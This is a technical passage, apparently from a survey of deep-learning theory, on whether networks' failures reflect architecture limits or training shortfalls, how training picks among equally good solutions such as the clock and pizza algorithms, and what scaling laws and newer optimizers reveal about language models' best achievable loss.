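Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained the same network in different ways. Their transformer has two layers with four attention heads each. It reads the digits of two four-digit numbers, last digit first, followed by a few fixed separator tokens, and then writes the eight digits of the product, also last digit first. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of the possible pairs, so it cannot succeed by memorization.

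In ordinary training, each example contains only the problem and the answer. In *implicit chain of thought*, a method from Deng and colleagues, every example at first also contains the worked steps of long multiplication. For $12 \times 34$, these are 48, 360, and the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the training program deletes eight more tokens from the start of the worked steps, until only the problem and the answer remain.

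| Training | Network | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer only | 2 layers, 4 heads | under 1% |
| Problem and answer only | 12 layers, 8 heads | under 1% |
| Worked steps, gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% |
| Problem and answer, with extra running-sum targets | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99% |

The two-layer machine can therefore multiply, but ordinary training failed to find the weights. The successful network got all 1,000 test products right, which puts its error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the architecture gap on this task is close to zero. Overfitting does not explain the failure, because the ordinary network also got only about 1% of its training examples right. Slightly more training would not have helped either, because the network's accuracy leveled off after 13 passes through the data and was the same after 60.

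If the 12-layer network's vectors and heads are at least as large as the two-layer network's, it can run the same program by having its extra layers contribute nothing, so its failure is also a training gap. Without the third row of the table, a reader would naturally conclude that transformers of this kind can't multiply.

A larger network's success could have been just as misleading. Bai and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues reached 95% accuracy with a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model. Someone comparing that model with the two-layer one might have concluded that multiplication takes far more than two layers.

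### Why the worked steps must disappear

The argument depends on removing the worked steps before the test. A model that still writes them runs dozens of extra forward passes, so it uses more computation than one that answers directly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that models trained on multiplication with the steps in every example quickly learned to answer correctly, but by writing the steps out. This result does not show whether any weights would let the same network answer directly.

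In Bai and colleagues' experiment, both two-layer networks received the same input at test time, including the separators, and ran one forward pass for each digit of the answer. The worked steps therefore affected only which weights training reached.

### How the successful network multiplies

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Long multiplication computes a running sum for each place $k$,

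$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry from the place to the right. The digit to write is the remainder when $\hat c_k$ is divided by 10. For $8331 \times 5015$, the products for the hundreds place are $3 \times 5$, $3 \times 1$ and $1 \times 0$, which add up to 18. The carry of 1 makes 19, so the network should write 9 and carry 1.

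The two layers divide up this work. In the first layer, each head attends to two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at the current position. The second layer retrieves this information from those positions. To produce the hundreds digit, for example, second-layer heads attend to the position of $b_0$, where the first layer has stored the pair $a_2, b_0$, and to the position of $b_2$, where it has stored the pairs $a_1, b_1$ and $a_0, b_2$. The hundreds place requires the products of these three pairs. Second-layer heads also attend to other positions, where the first layer has stored the pairs for the carry.

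The ordinary network has no such arrangement. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the scores for each output digit moved. In the successful network, the outputs responded to the digits they should depend on, but in the ordinary network, the middle outputs did not respond to some of those digits. Bai and colleagues also used a linear formula to estimate the running sum from the second layer's vectors, and the errors were much smaller for the successful network.

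The ordinary network learned the last two digits and the first digit of the product almost immediately, and the hundreds digit somewhat later. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. It got about 81% of individual digits right, so a digit-by-digit score would have made the failure look mild. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern when transformers multiplied 40-digit numbers by a single digit. They learned the answer from both ends at the same time, whatever order they had to write the digits in.

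If ordinary training fails because the running sum is missing, supplying it should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running sum, $\hat c_k$, at every digit of the answer, adding its squared error to the usual loss. The network reached 99% accuracy without worked steps at any point, learning the outer digits first and then the inner ones. The readouts don't feed into the answer, so removing them after training leaves the original architecture.

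This supports their account of what the ordinary network lacks, but it doesn't show what kind of obstacle keeps the network from learning. They describe the failed run as stuck in a local optimum, though a loss that stays flat for 60 passes could also indicate a long plateau.

Changing only the choice of examples can also be enough, as with the carry-heavy examples for addition and the easy-to-hard examples for composition.

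### A machine on which multiplication is easy

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, agrees that network size is not what stops transformers from multiplying numbers of a fixed length. Wei cites Qiu and colleagues, who raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as reversing the digits and training on short numbers first. But Wei thinks the problem is the combination of input format and architecture, because together they force the network to gather information from distant positions.

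Wei's alternative multiplies two binary numbers by first putting the product of every pair of bits in a grid. A network with 321 weights then repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbors until nothing changes. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it then multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 bits.

That network is very different from a two-layer transformer. Its grid contains all the partial products before it starts, and its number of updates grows with the length of the numbers, whereas the transformer always has two layers. The result shows how much a better format and architecture can simplify the task. It doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues, whose network has to collect digits from distant positions because its input is a single line of digits.

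Wei also trained five other networks on the grid, including a transformer with 6,625 weights. They all learned to predict a single update perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes the failure to their architectures, but trained each one with only one method, so better weights may exist.

### Learning from a larger network

In *distillation*, a researcher who already has a more accurate network, the *teacher*, trains a smaller one, the *student*, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If the student does better than a network with the same architecture trained on the original labels, the network trained on labels fell short of what its architecture can do.

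*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) tried this with networks that have a single hidden layer. In speech recognition, a network with 8,000 hidden units misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds after training on labels. A student of the same size, trained to imitate nine convolutional networks, misidentified 21.6%, slightly fewer than a three-layer network with about as many weights (21.9%). The student had an extra linear layer to speed up training, but that layer can be merged into the next, so a network with a single hidden layer can compute the same function. On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional layer in front, imitation reduced the error from 21.8% to 14.2%.

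Ba and Caruana concluded that the learning and regularization procedures were the main limitation, and they saw little evidence of limited capacity. But some of the improvement probably came from a sample gap. Their shallow networks overfitted when trained on labels, and on CIFAR-10 the teacher also labeled a million additional images. Even in the speech task, where the student used the same recordings, the teacher could correct wrong labels and provide a probability for every possible sound. The experiment shows that the label-trained network fell short of what its architecture could do, but not how much of the shortfall came from the training procedure and how much from the sample gap.

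Training on fresh data avoids this ambiguity. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens without repeating any. Adding a teacher lowered its perplexity on new text of the same kind by up to 4.3%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so the loss fell by up to about 0.044 nats per token. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, lowered perplexity by 1.0%, which isn't much more than the chance variation between two ordinary runs at this size, whose perplexities were 12.1 and 12.2.

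Longer training revealed a larger shortfall in the 50-billion-token run than any teacher did. An ordinary run of the same network on 300 billion tokens had a perplexity of 10.2, about 0.18 nats better. For a language model, training longer may be a more informative test than using a teacher.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or computation, which grew with the size of the student. In these experiments the teacher mostly made up for limited data or computation. The worked steps in the multiplication experiment did more than that, since ordinary training there made no progress however long it ran.

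A student may also gain little from a teacher that is too good for it. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. Lu and Liu saw signs of the same effect. Their largest teacher improved the student's perplexity by 4.3% after training on 80 billion tokens, but by only 4.0% after training on 300 billion. So if a strong teacher doesn't help, the student isn't necessarily at its limit.

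### Starting from a larger network's weights

*Pruning* removes part of a trained network and keeps the remaining weights. The result is a smaller architecture, which a researcher can train either from those weights or from random ones. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared these two starting points using the architecture of the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. They trained the full network on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They then trained the same small networks from random weights, once on 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for five of the eight pruning variants.

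| Pruning method | What it removes | Pruned start | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Minitron-width | Parts of layers | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| FLAP | Parts of layers | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Both | 8.63 | 11.28 | 8.85 |
| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |

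The pruned start always beat the shorter random run, but it also had the benefit of the first 200 billion tokens. Against the longer random run, it had lower perplexity in four of the eight variants and higher perplexity in the other four. Xu and colleagues summarize this as an advantage that holds only when pruning removes individual weights. But in their own results, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which remove larger pieces, also had lower perplexity than the longer random run.

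Which start wins doesn't matter much for judging a network's limits, because either result shows that the losing run fell short of a loss the network can reach. On this text, the random start fell at least 0.10 nats per token short for the FLAP network, and the pruned start fell at least 0.04 short for the Minitron-width one. Wikipedia text is not what these models trained on, so the differences in population loss may not be the same. When Xu and colleagues removed about 81% of the parameters, the pruned start's advantage over the shorter random run nearly vanished. This suggests that the remaining weights were no longer a useful starting point, but it doesn't imply that either run had found the best program.

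A pruned image classifier's accuracy can depend on its starting weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) removed 90% of the weights from a network trained on CIFAR-10, reset the rest to their values from early in the original training, and retrained it. The retrained network was 91.15% accurate, compared with 88.68% when the starting values came from a different run.

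They suspected that the pattern of surviving connections did not match the second run, whose units had taken on different roles. Reordering the units in the pattern to match that run raised accuracy to 89.38%. Reordering only renames the units, so the pruned network can compute the same set of functions as before, and the improvement can't come from extra capacity. But these accuracies were measured on test images, so the differences may partly reflect overfitting.

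### When every method fails

Failed training runs would be good evidence of an architecture's limit if training reliably found good weights whenever they existed. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a case where a perfect solution was known to exist. The student had the same architecture as its teacher, a 20-layer image classifier with shortcut connections, so the teacher's own weights would make it match the teacher perfectly.

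The student chose the same category as the teacher for 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and for 83% after 5,000 passes. Switching to the Adam optimizer lowered agreement, and starting from the teacher's initial weights did not improve it on new images. Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way along the line from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way along was not enough, but at three eighths, agreement jumped to almost 100%.

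Someone who didn't have the teacher's weights could easily have blamed the network's size. The same doubt applies to *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), which extended the experiments of Ba and Caruana. Students with only one or two convolutional layers were much less accurate than deeper networks with the same number of weights, even when trained to imitate deep networks. That may well be a limit of shallow networks, but the results don't prove it, because training may have missed better weights.

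A researcher can test how strongly such failures suggest a limit of the architecture by repeating Stanton and colleagues' experiment on the same network. The researcher gives one copy of the network weights that compute something about as hard as the real task, then trains a second copy to imitate the first. If the available training methods can't recover this known program, their failure on the real task is very weak evidence of a limit. If they recover it every time, the failure is stronger evidence, although the best program for the real task may still be harder to find.

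## When several programs are equally good, which one training picks

A network whose loss is as low as its architecture allows is running one of the best programs it can run. Usually many programs tie for the lowest loss, so we can't tell from the loss alone which one training found.

Some ties come from symmetry. Hidden units can swap places, so a layer of 100 units has 100!, or about $10^{158}$, equivalent arrangements. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. These ties are harmless because the programs do the same arithmetic under different labels or scales.

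Programs can also tie when they use different algorithms to compute the same function. A person can work out 25 × 12 as 250 + 50 or as 100 × 3, and no one can tell which from the answer alone.

Finally, two programs can agree on every input in the task but differ on others. Shaw and colleagues' compiled and trained parity transformers both got every training string right, but only the compiled one worked on longer strings. The linear-attention layer's best programs don't differ in this way, because they all compute the same function, one step of gradient descent.

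### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Many of the networks placed the numbers at equal intervals around a circle, like the hours on a clock, but not all used the circle in the same way. A 12-hour clock is enough to show the difference.

The *clock* algorithm adds angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° past a full turn. That is one o'clock. The network stores every angle as a cosine and a sine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

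$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Attention can supply the multiplication, since it multiplies vectors by shares that depend on the input.

The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, which is half of 30°. Every pair of hours that adds to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the center, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which is like finding the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. This requires absolute values but no multiplication, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

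The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one pizza network, using a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of the sums, while the full network was right on all of them.

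If $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two inputs and $z$ is the angle of a possible answer, the two algorithms give that answer these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(x+y-z) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\right| \cos(x+y-z)$$

Both algorithms give the correct answer the highest score, so they tie in accuracy. For 10 + 3, however, the pizza scores are only 26% as large, which makes the network less confident. Under cross-entropy, the algorithms tie exactly only in the limit of infinitely large weights, where both losses approach zero. A penalty on large weights could favor one algorithm over the other.

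Zhong and colleagues could change which of the two algorithms a network learned by adjusting a setting they call the attention rate. At a rate of 1 the network has ordinary attention, at 0 it attends equally to all positions, and in between it mixes the two. One-layer networks of width 128 learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a sharp transition. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

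Changing the attention rate changes the machine, so the experiment doesn't directly compare two programs for one machine. But a network with ordinary attention can attend equally to all positions if its queries are zero, so it can run the pizza algorithm too, although training usually leads it to a different algorithm.

Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues leave the other solutions largely unexplained.

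### Whether the two algorithms are really different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza networks learn the same algorithm. They examined the values that attention passes to groups of feedforward units that respond to the same circle. If attention had already added the angles, these values would form a circle. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock network, the values instead formed a filled disc, as sums of two points on a circle do, and the pizza network's disc looked almost identical. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity.

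But the disagreement isn't over. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two numbers. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied it to their own networks, its values still differed greatly between networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention, although they could not use it to classify every network. They also found that a few units in the networks with ordinary attention respond to the sum of the angles, as expected under the clock algorithm.

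*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a coarser description that fits both. Each group of units narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and combining the groups leaves one answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and a claim about a network's algorithm should specify the level of detail.

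### How varied the solutions can be

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings such as `[()]`, where brackets must close in the right order. The textbook algorithm keeps a list of the open brackets and closes the most recent one first, so one might expect a transformer to attend to the last bracket still open.

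Wen and colleagues analyze two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They prove that, under mild conditions, the second layer can predict the next bracket optimally for strings of every length only if the effects of matching brackets cancel out. For example, the same brackets can follow `[`, `[()`, and `[` followed by a thousand copies of `()`. If each copy affected the second layer's output, their combined effect would eventually drown out the information about `[`.

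Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that attends equally to every bracket. With equal attention, each opening bracket adds a vector and its matching closing bracket subtracts the same vector, so only the unclosed brackets affect the result. One cannot infer the nesting from such a network's attention pattern. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be equal everywhere and trained the remaining weights, the network reached more than 99% accuracy.

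Ordinary training also produces very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. Each network correctly predicted at least 97% of closing brackets on strings like those in training. They compared networks trained from 40 random initializations by adding up the squared differences between each pair's attention patterns on one 16-bracket string. The average was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they fixed the first layer's output to one simple form, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore depends on the first layer being free to vary.

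These networks are only near the optimum, and at 97% accuracy their losses can still differ slightly. They differ more on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, where accuracy was far from perfect and was lower for networks in which matching brackets canceled less completely. Wen and colleagues then penalized networks for changing a prediction when extra matched brackets came before the string. The penalty improved accuracy on long strings, so it helped training choose among programs that perform almost equally well on short strings.

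### The optimizer as a tie-breaker

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they lead to. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach. They call this smaller set the network's effective expressivity, close to what we have called the reachable set. For example, recurrent networks can in principle run any computer program, but gradient descent may be unable to find some of them because the gradient vanishes over long computations.

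The main experiments by Pascanu and colleagues use MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one experiment, a small network with one hidden layer learned three versions of the task in a row, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo from identical starting weights, with ten random seeds. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for another. After the network had learned all three versions, Shampoo gave the best average accuracy across them. In a network with 100 hidden units, it also produced representations that took up fewer dimensions.

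In another experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier pairs. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. It forgot less with Shampoo.

These experiments show that the optimizer affects the solution, but they are imperfect examples of ties. The networks ended with different accuracies on the whole set of tasks, so some programs were better than others. Pascanu and colleagues also tuned the other training settings separately for each optimizer.

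Their third example is a method for finding *sparse* solutions, in which most weights are close to zero and can be removed. The method, called power-propagation, writes each weight as $\theta = \phi|\phi|^{\alpha-1}$ with $\alpha > 1$ and trains $\phi$. For $\alpha = 2$, a small gradient step on $\phi$ changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta \approx -4\eta\,|\theta|\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

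A weight of 0.01 therefore moves only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small. Pascanu and colleagues point out that the optimizer could instead scale its steps by a power of $|\theta|$, leaving the network unchanged. The network can compute the same functions either way, and only the path training takes through them changes. They also concede that reparameterizing a network's weights might achieve anything a new optimizer can.

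Comparing networks at equal loss is a more direct test. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly an Adam-like optimizer adjusts its steps to each weight's past gradients. When they compared runs at the same training loss in controlled experiments, the effect of the learning rate mostly disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate mainly changed how far training had progressed. The effect of the adjustment remained because the runs still distributed their updates differently among the weights. On a standard image task, a stronger adjustment lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. The measurements describe how training changed the weights, so they don't show that the finished networks used different algorithms.

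Kumar and colleagues made a related comparison in 2025, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from an evolutionary search guided by people's choices, and others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks were organized around recognizable parts of the picture, while the trained ones were much more tangled. The two methods differed in more than their update rule, because the people guiding the search did not start with a particular picture in mind.

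### How much the architecture decides

If far more weight settings compute one function than another, even a random choice of weights will favor the first function. For example, a network that returns $w_1 w_2 x$, where each weight can be $-1$, 0 or 1, has nine weight settings. Five make it always return 0, two make it return $x$ and two make it return $-x$. Some researchers think that this kind of bias, which comes from the architecture alone, explains most of what training finds. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent finds each function about as often as it would turn up among random weights that fit the data. Their approximation assumes infinitely wide networks.

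*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on real networks. One of its methods, guess and check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, these networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

The networks in this comparison perform equally well on the training sample but may differ in population loss. The comparison therefore tests the gap between sample and population performance more than how training chooses among equally good programs. It is still relevant because a bias toward certain functions could determine both the gap and the choice.

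*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) provides theoretical support by considering a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn at random from all those that fit $n$ examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, then with high probability the random network's error rate on new examples is at most about $wdWD/n$, up to constants and logarithms. For $w = 10$, $d = 2$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, $wdWD$ is 200,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The large network can contain the small one in enormously many ways, because most of its units can compute almost anything as long as their outputs don't affect the useful ones. Nobody could sample weights this way at a realistic scale, and the theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent would do better.

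In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found that the original had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method.

| Method | Starting weights | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
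| Gradient descent | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent | Standard, smaller scale | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from the larger weights. These produce very large output scores, so the gradient almost vanishes and learning practically stops as soon as the network gets every training image right. The scale makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which digit scores highest. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check, it improved nearly all of them.

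Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with guess and check, so the benefit of width comes from training. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and worse or no better with gradient descent, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

Both sides are partly right, at least for tiny training sets. Random weights that fit 16 images do far better than chance on new ones, and that advantage must come from the architecture. Well-initialized gradient descent adds another 13.5 percentage points. The two gradient-descent rows differ because of their starting weights, so it is more accurate to say that the whole training procedure picks the program, not just the update rule.

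Guess and check can't answer the question for realistic training sets, because a random yes-or-no function fits 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries and 100 examples about once in $10^{30}$. The experiments also measure only accuracy, so they don't show which algorithm the networks use.

### What a near-optimal loss establishes

Reaching the best possible loss supports claims about a network's outputs on the training distribution, but not about how it computes them.

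If a network's loss is close to the Bayes-optimal loss, its predictions must be close to the Bayes-optimal ones on average. When its cross-entropy loss exceeds the optimum by $\epsilon$ nats, the probability it gives any outcome differs from the Bayes-optimal one by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ on average. Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer transformers were within about 0.002 bits of the Bayes-optimal loss, so their probabilities were off by at most about 0.026 on average, though their predictions for rare inputs could still be badly wrong.

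When there is an architecture gap, even the function may not be unique. Şimşek and colleagues' 4-unit student copies three of its teacher's 12 units and averages the rest. The three can be chosen in 220 ways, which all give the same loss but compute different functions, even on ordinary inputs. In such cases, a claim about the function requires either proving that it is unique, as has been done for linear attention, or checking the network's outputs directly.

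We have to test a network on other inputs to support claims about how it behaves on them, and inspect the network itself to support claims about its algorithm. Inspecting only one part is not enough. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers of the same size can share any one weight matrix we choose and still compute very different functions.

A more informative test is to change the network and check whether it fails where the proposed algorithm would. Zhong and colleagues did this by removing all but one circle from their networks. The pizza network then failed on pairs of numbers at particular distances from each other, as expected from the pizza algorithm, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

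## Judging large language models

Nobody knows the best program for a transformer with billions of weights that predicts ordinary text. We also don't know the Bayes-optimal loss for such text, so we can't judge the network the way we judged Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer ones. Researchers can still extrapolate from many training runs to estimate the value the loss is approaching, and they can look for better weights for the same architecture.

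### The three terms of a scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the final loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

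The fit determines the constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. They interpret the second term as how far a perfectly trained transformer with $N$ parameters falls short of that ideal, and in an appendix they define it using the transformer of that size with the lowest expected loss. They attribute the third term to training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. On this interpretation, $E$ is the Bayes-optimal loss, the second term is the architecture gap, and the third combines the sample gap and the training gap.

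The original constants were slightly wrong because the fitting procedure stopped before it found the best ones. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of $1.82 + 0.18 + 0.17 = 2.17$ nats per token. With ten times as many tokens, the third term falls to 0.08. As the number of tokens grows without limit, the loss approaches 2.00.

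The original constants, before rounding, give $1.69 + 0.19 + 0.27 = 2.15$ for the same model. This total differs from the previous one by only 0.02, but the first and third terms each differ by about 0.1. The training runs therefore determine the total much better than they determine how it splits into terms, so 0.18 nats is an uncertain estimate of this model's architecture gap.

### What the size term can and cannot show

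Treating $A/N^\alpha$ as the architecture gap has a more basic problem. Hoffmann and colleagues' definition refers to the best program, but they measured only trained networks, so their fit can only estimate the loss that this kind of training approaches as the number of tokens grows.

Suppose such training always ended at least 0.1 nats above the best program, however many tokens it used. If the shortfall shrank as networks grew, the fit would include it in $A/N^\alpha$. If it were the same at every size, the fit would include it in $E$. In both cases the formula would match the data just as well. So if the extrapolation is right, all we can conclude is that

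$$L(\theta^*) \le E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best program has a loss of at most about 2.00 nats. The fitted $E$ isn't a lower bound on that loss, because it may be higher than the true entropy of text.

The extrapolation is also uncertain. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the effects of model size and data are not independent, as the standard formula assumes. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power:

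$$L(N, D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^k + E$$

On Videau and colleagues' own collection of 134 training runs, the best $k$ was 0.31. The new formula reduced the average error in predicting the loss of runs larger than any used in the fit from 5.2% to 0.7%, and lowered the fitted $E$ from 1.75 to 1.14. For a 7-billion-parameter model with unlimited data, their rounded constants put the loss about 0.2 nats above $E$ with the standard formula and about 0.7 nats above $E$ with the new one, so the apparent architecture gap more than triples for the same networks. Videau and colleagues warn against taking the low $E$ literally, since none of their runs are large enough for the loss to level off. On Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the new formula was about as accurate as the standard one.

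Even with a fixed formula, different constants can fit equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published collections of training runs, including the one from Besiroglu and colleagues. They searched for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting method, then extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Their predictions of how much computation it would take to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Estimating the limit for unlimited data requires extrapolating even further.

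### Newer models of the same size

A more direct approach is to find better weights for the same architecture and task. There seem to be many examples of this, since newer language models often do much better than older ones of the same size.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses *capability density* to measure a model's ability per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that capability density on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model needs half as many parameters to match one from 3.5 months earlier.

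*Densing Law of LLMs* attributes the gains to better data, algorithms and architectures together. Judging the older models requires separating these causes. A new architecture is a different machine, so its success doesn't show that better weights existed for the older network. The same applies to a model that writes a longer chain of thought.

Better data is a more complicated case because it can change the task. If the task is to predict the training text, filtering that text changes the task, and the old and new losses aren't comparable. But if the task is a fixed benchmark, the training text is only a means of finding good weights. If a newer model with the same architecture scores higher, the older model's weights were not the best for that benchmark. One has to check that the newer model didn't train on the test questions, because training on them could raise its score without making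 it better at similar questions.

Changing the optimizer, learning rate or number of steps alters neither the machine nor the task. The density trend combines all these changes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement the older networks could have achieved. Experiments that change only the training are more informative.

### Better optimizers

Most language models have been trained with AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately. Two newer optimizers, Muon and SOAP, instead use the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. Muon adjusts each update so that it has about the same strength in every direction. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates, which it chooses using the same statistics as the Shampoo optimizer.

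*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports these validation losses for models of three sizes:

| Optimizer | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.370 | 3.040 | 2.847 |
| Muon | 3.313 | 2.998 | 2.806 |
| SOAP | 3.305 | 2.983 | 2.791 |

At 760 million parameters, SOAP's loss was 0.056 nats lower than AdamW's, about ten times the reported uncertainty. The loss of the network trained with AdamW was therefore at least about 0.056 nats higher than the best program's. SOAP's steps took 2.3 times as long, which matters to someone with a fixed computing budget but doesn't affect which weights are better.

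The advantage persists in much larger models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, some on 3 trillion tokens, and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The largest model, which uses about 8 billion of its parameters for each token, reached a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even though the Muon run used batches twice as large and so took fewer steps. But weights that predict text better aren't necessarily better for every other task. The model trained with Muon averaged higher on coding benchmarks (63.5% compared with 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% compared with 84.0%).

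Do these optimizers only speed up training, or do they also lower the loss that it approaches? Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tried to separate the two effects using more than 250 runs with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the standard formula to the AdamW runs, kept its constants, and gave every other optimizer two factors:

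$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^\alpha} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^\beta}$$

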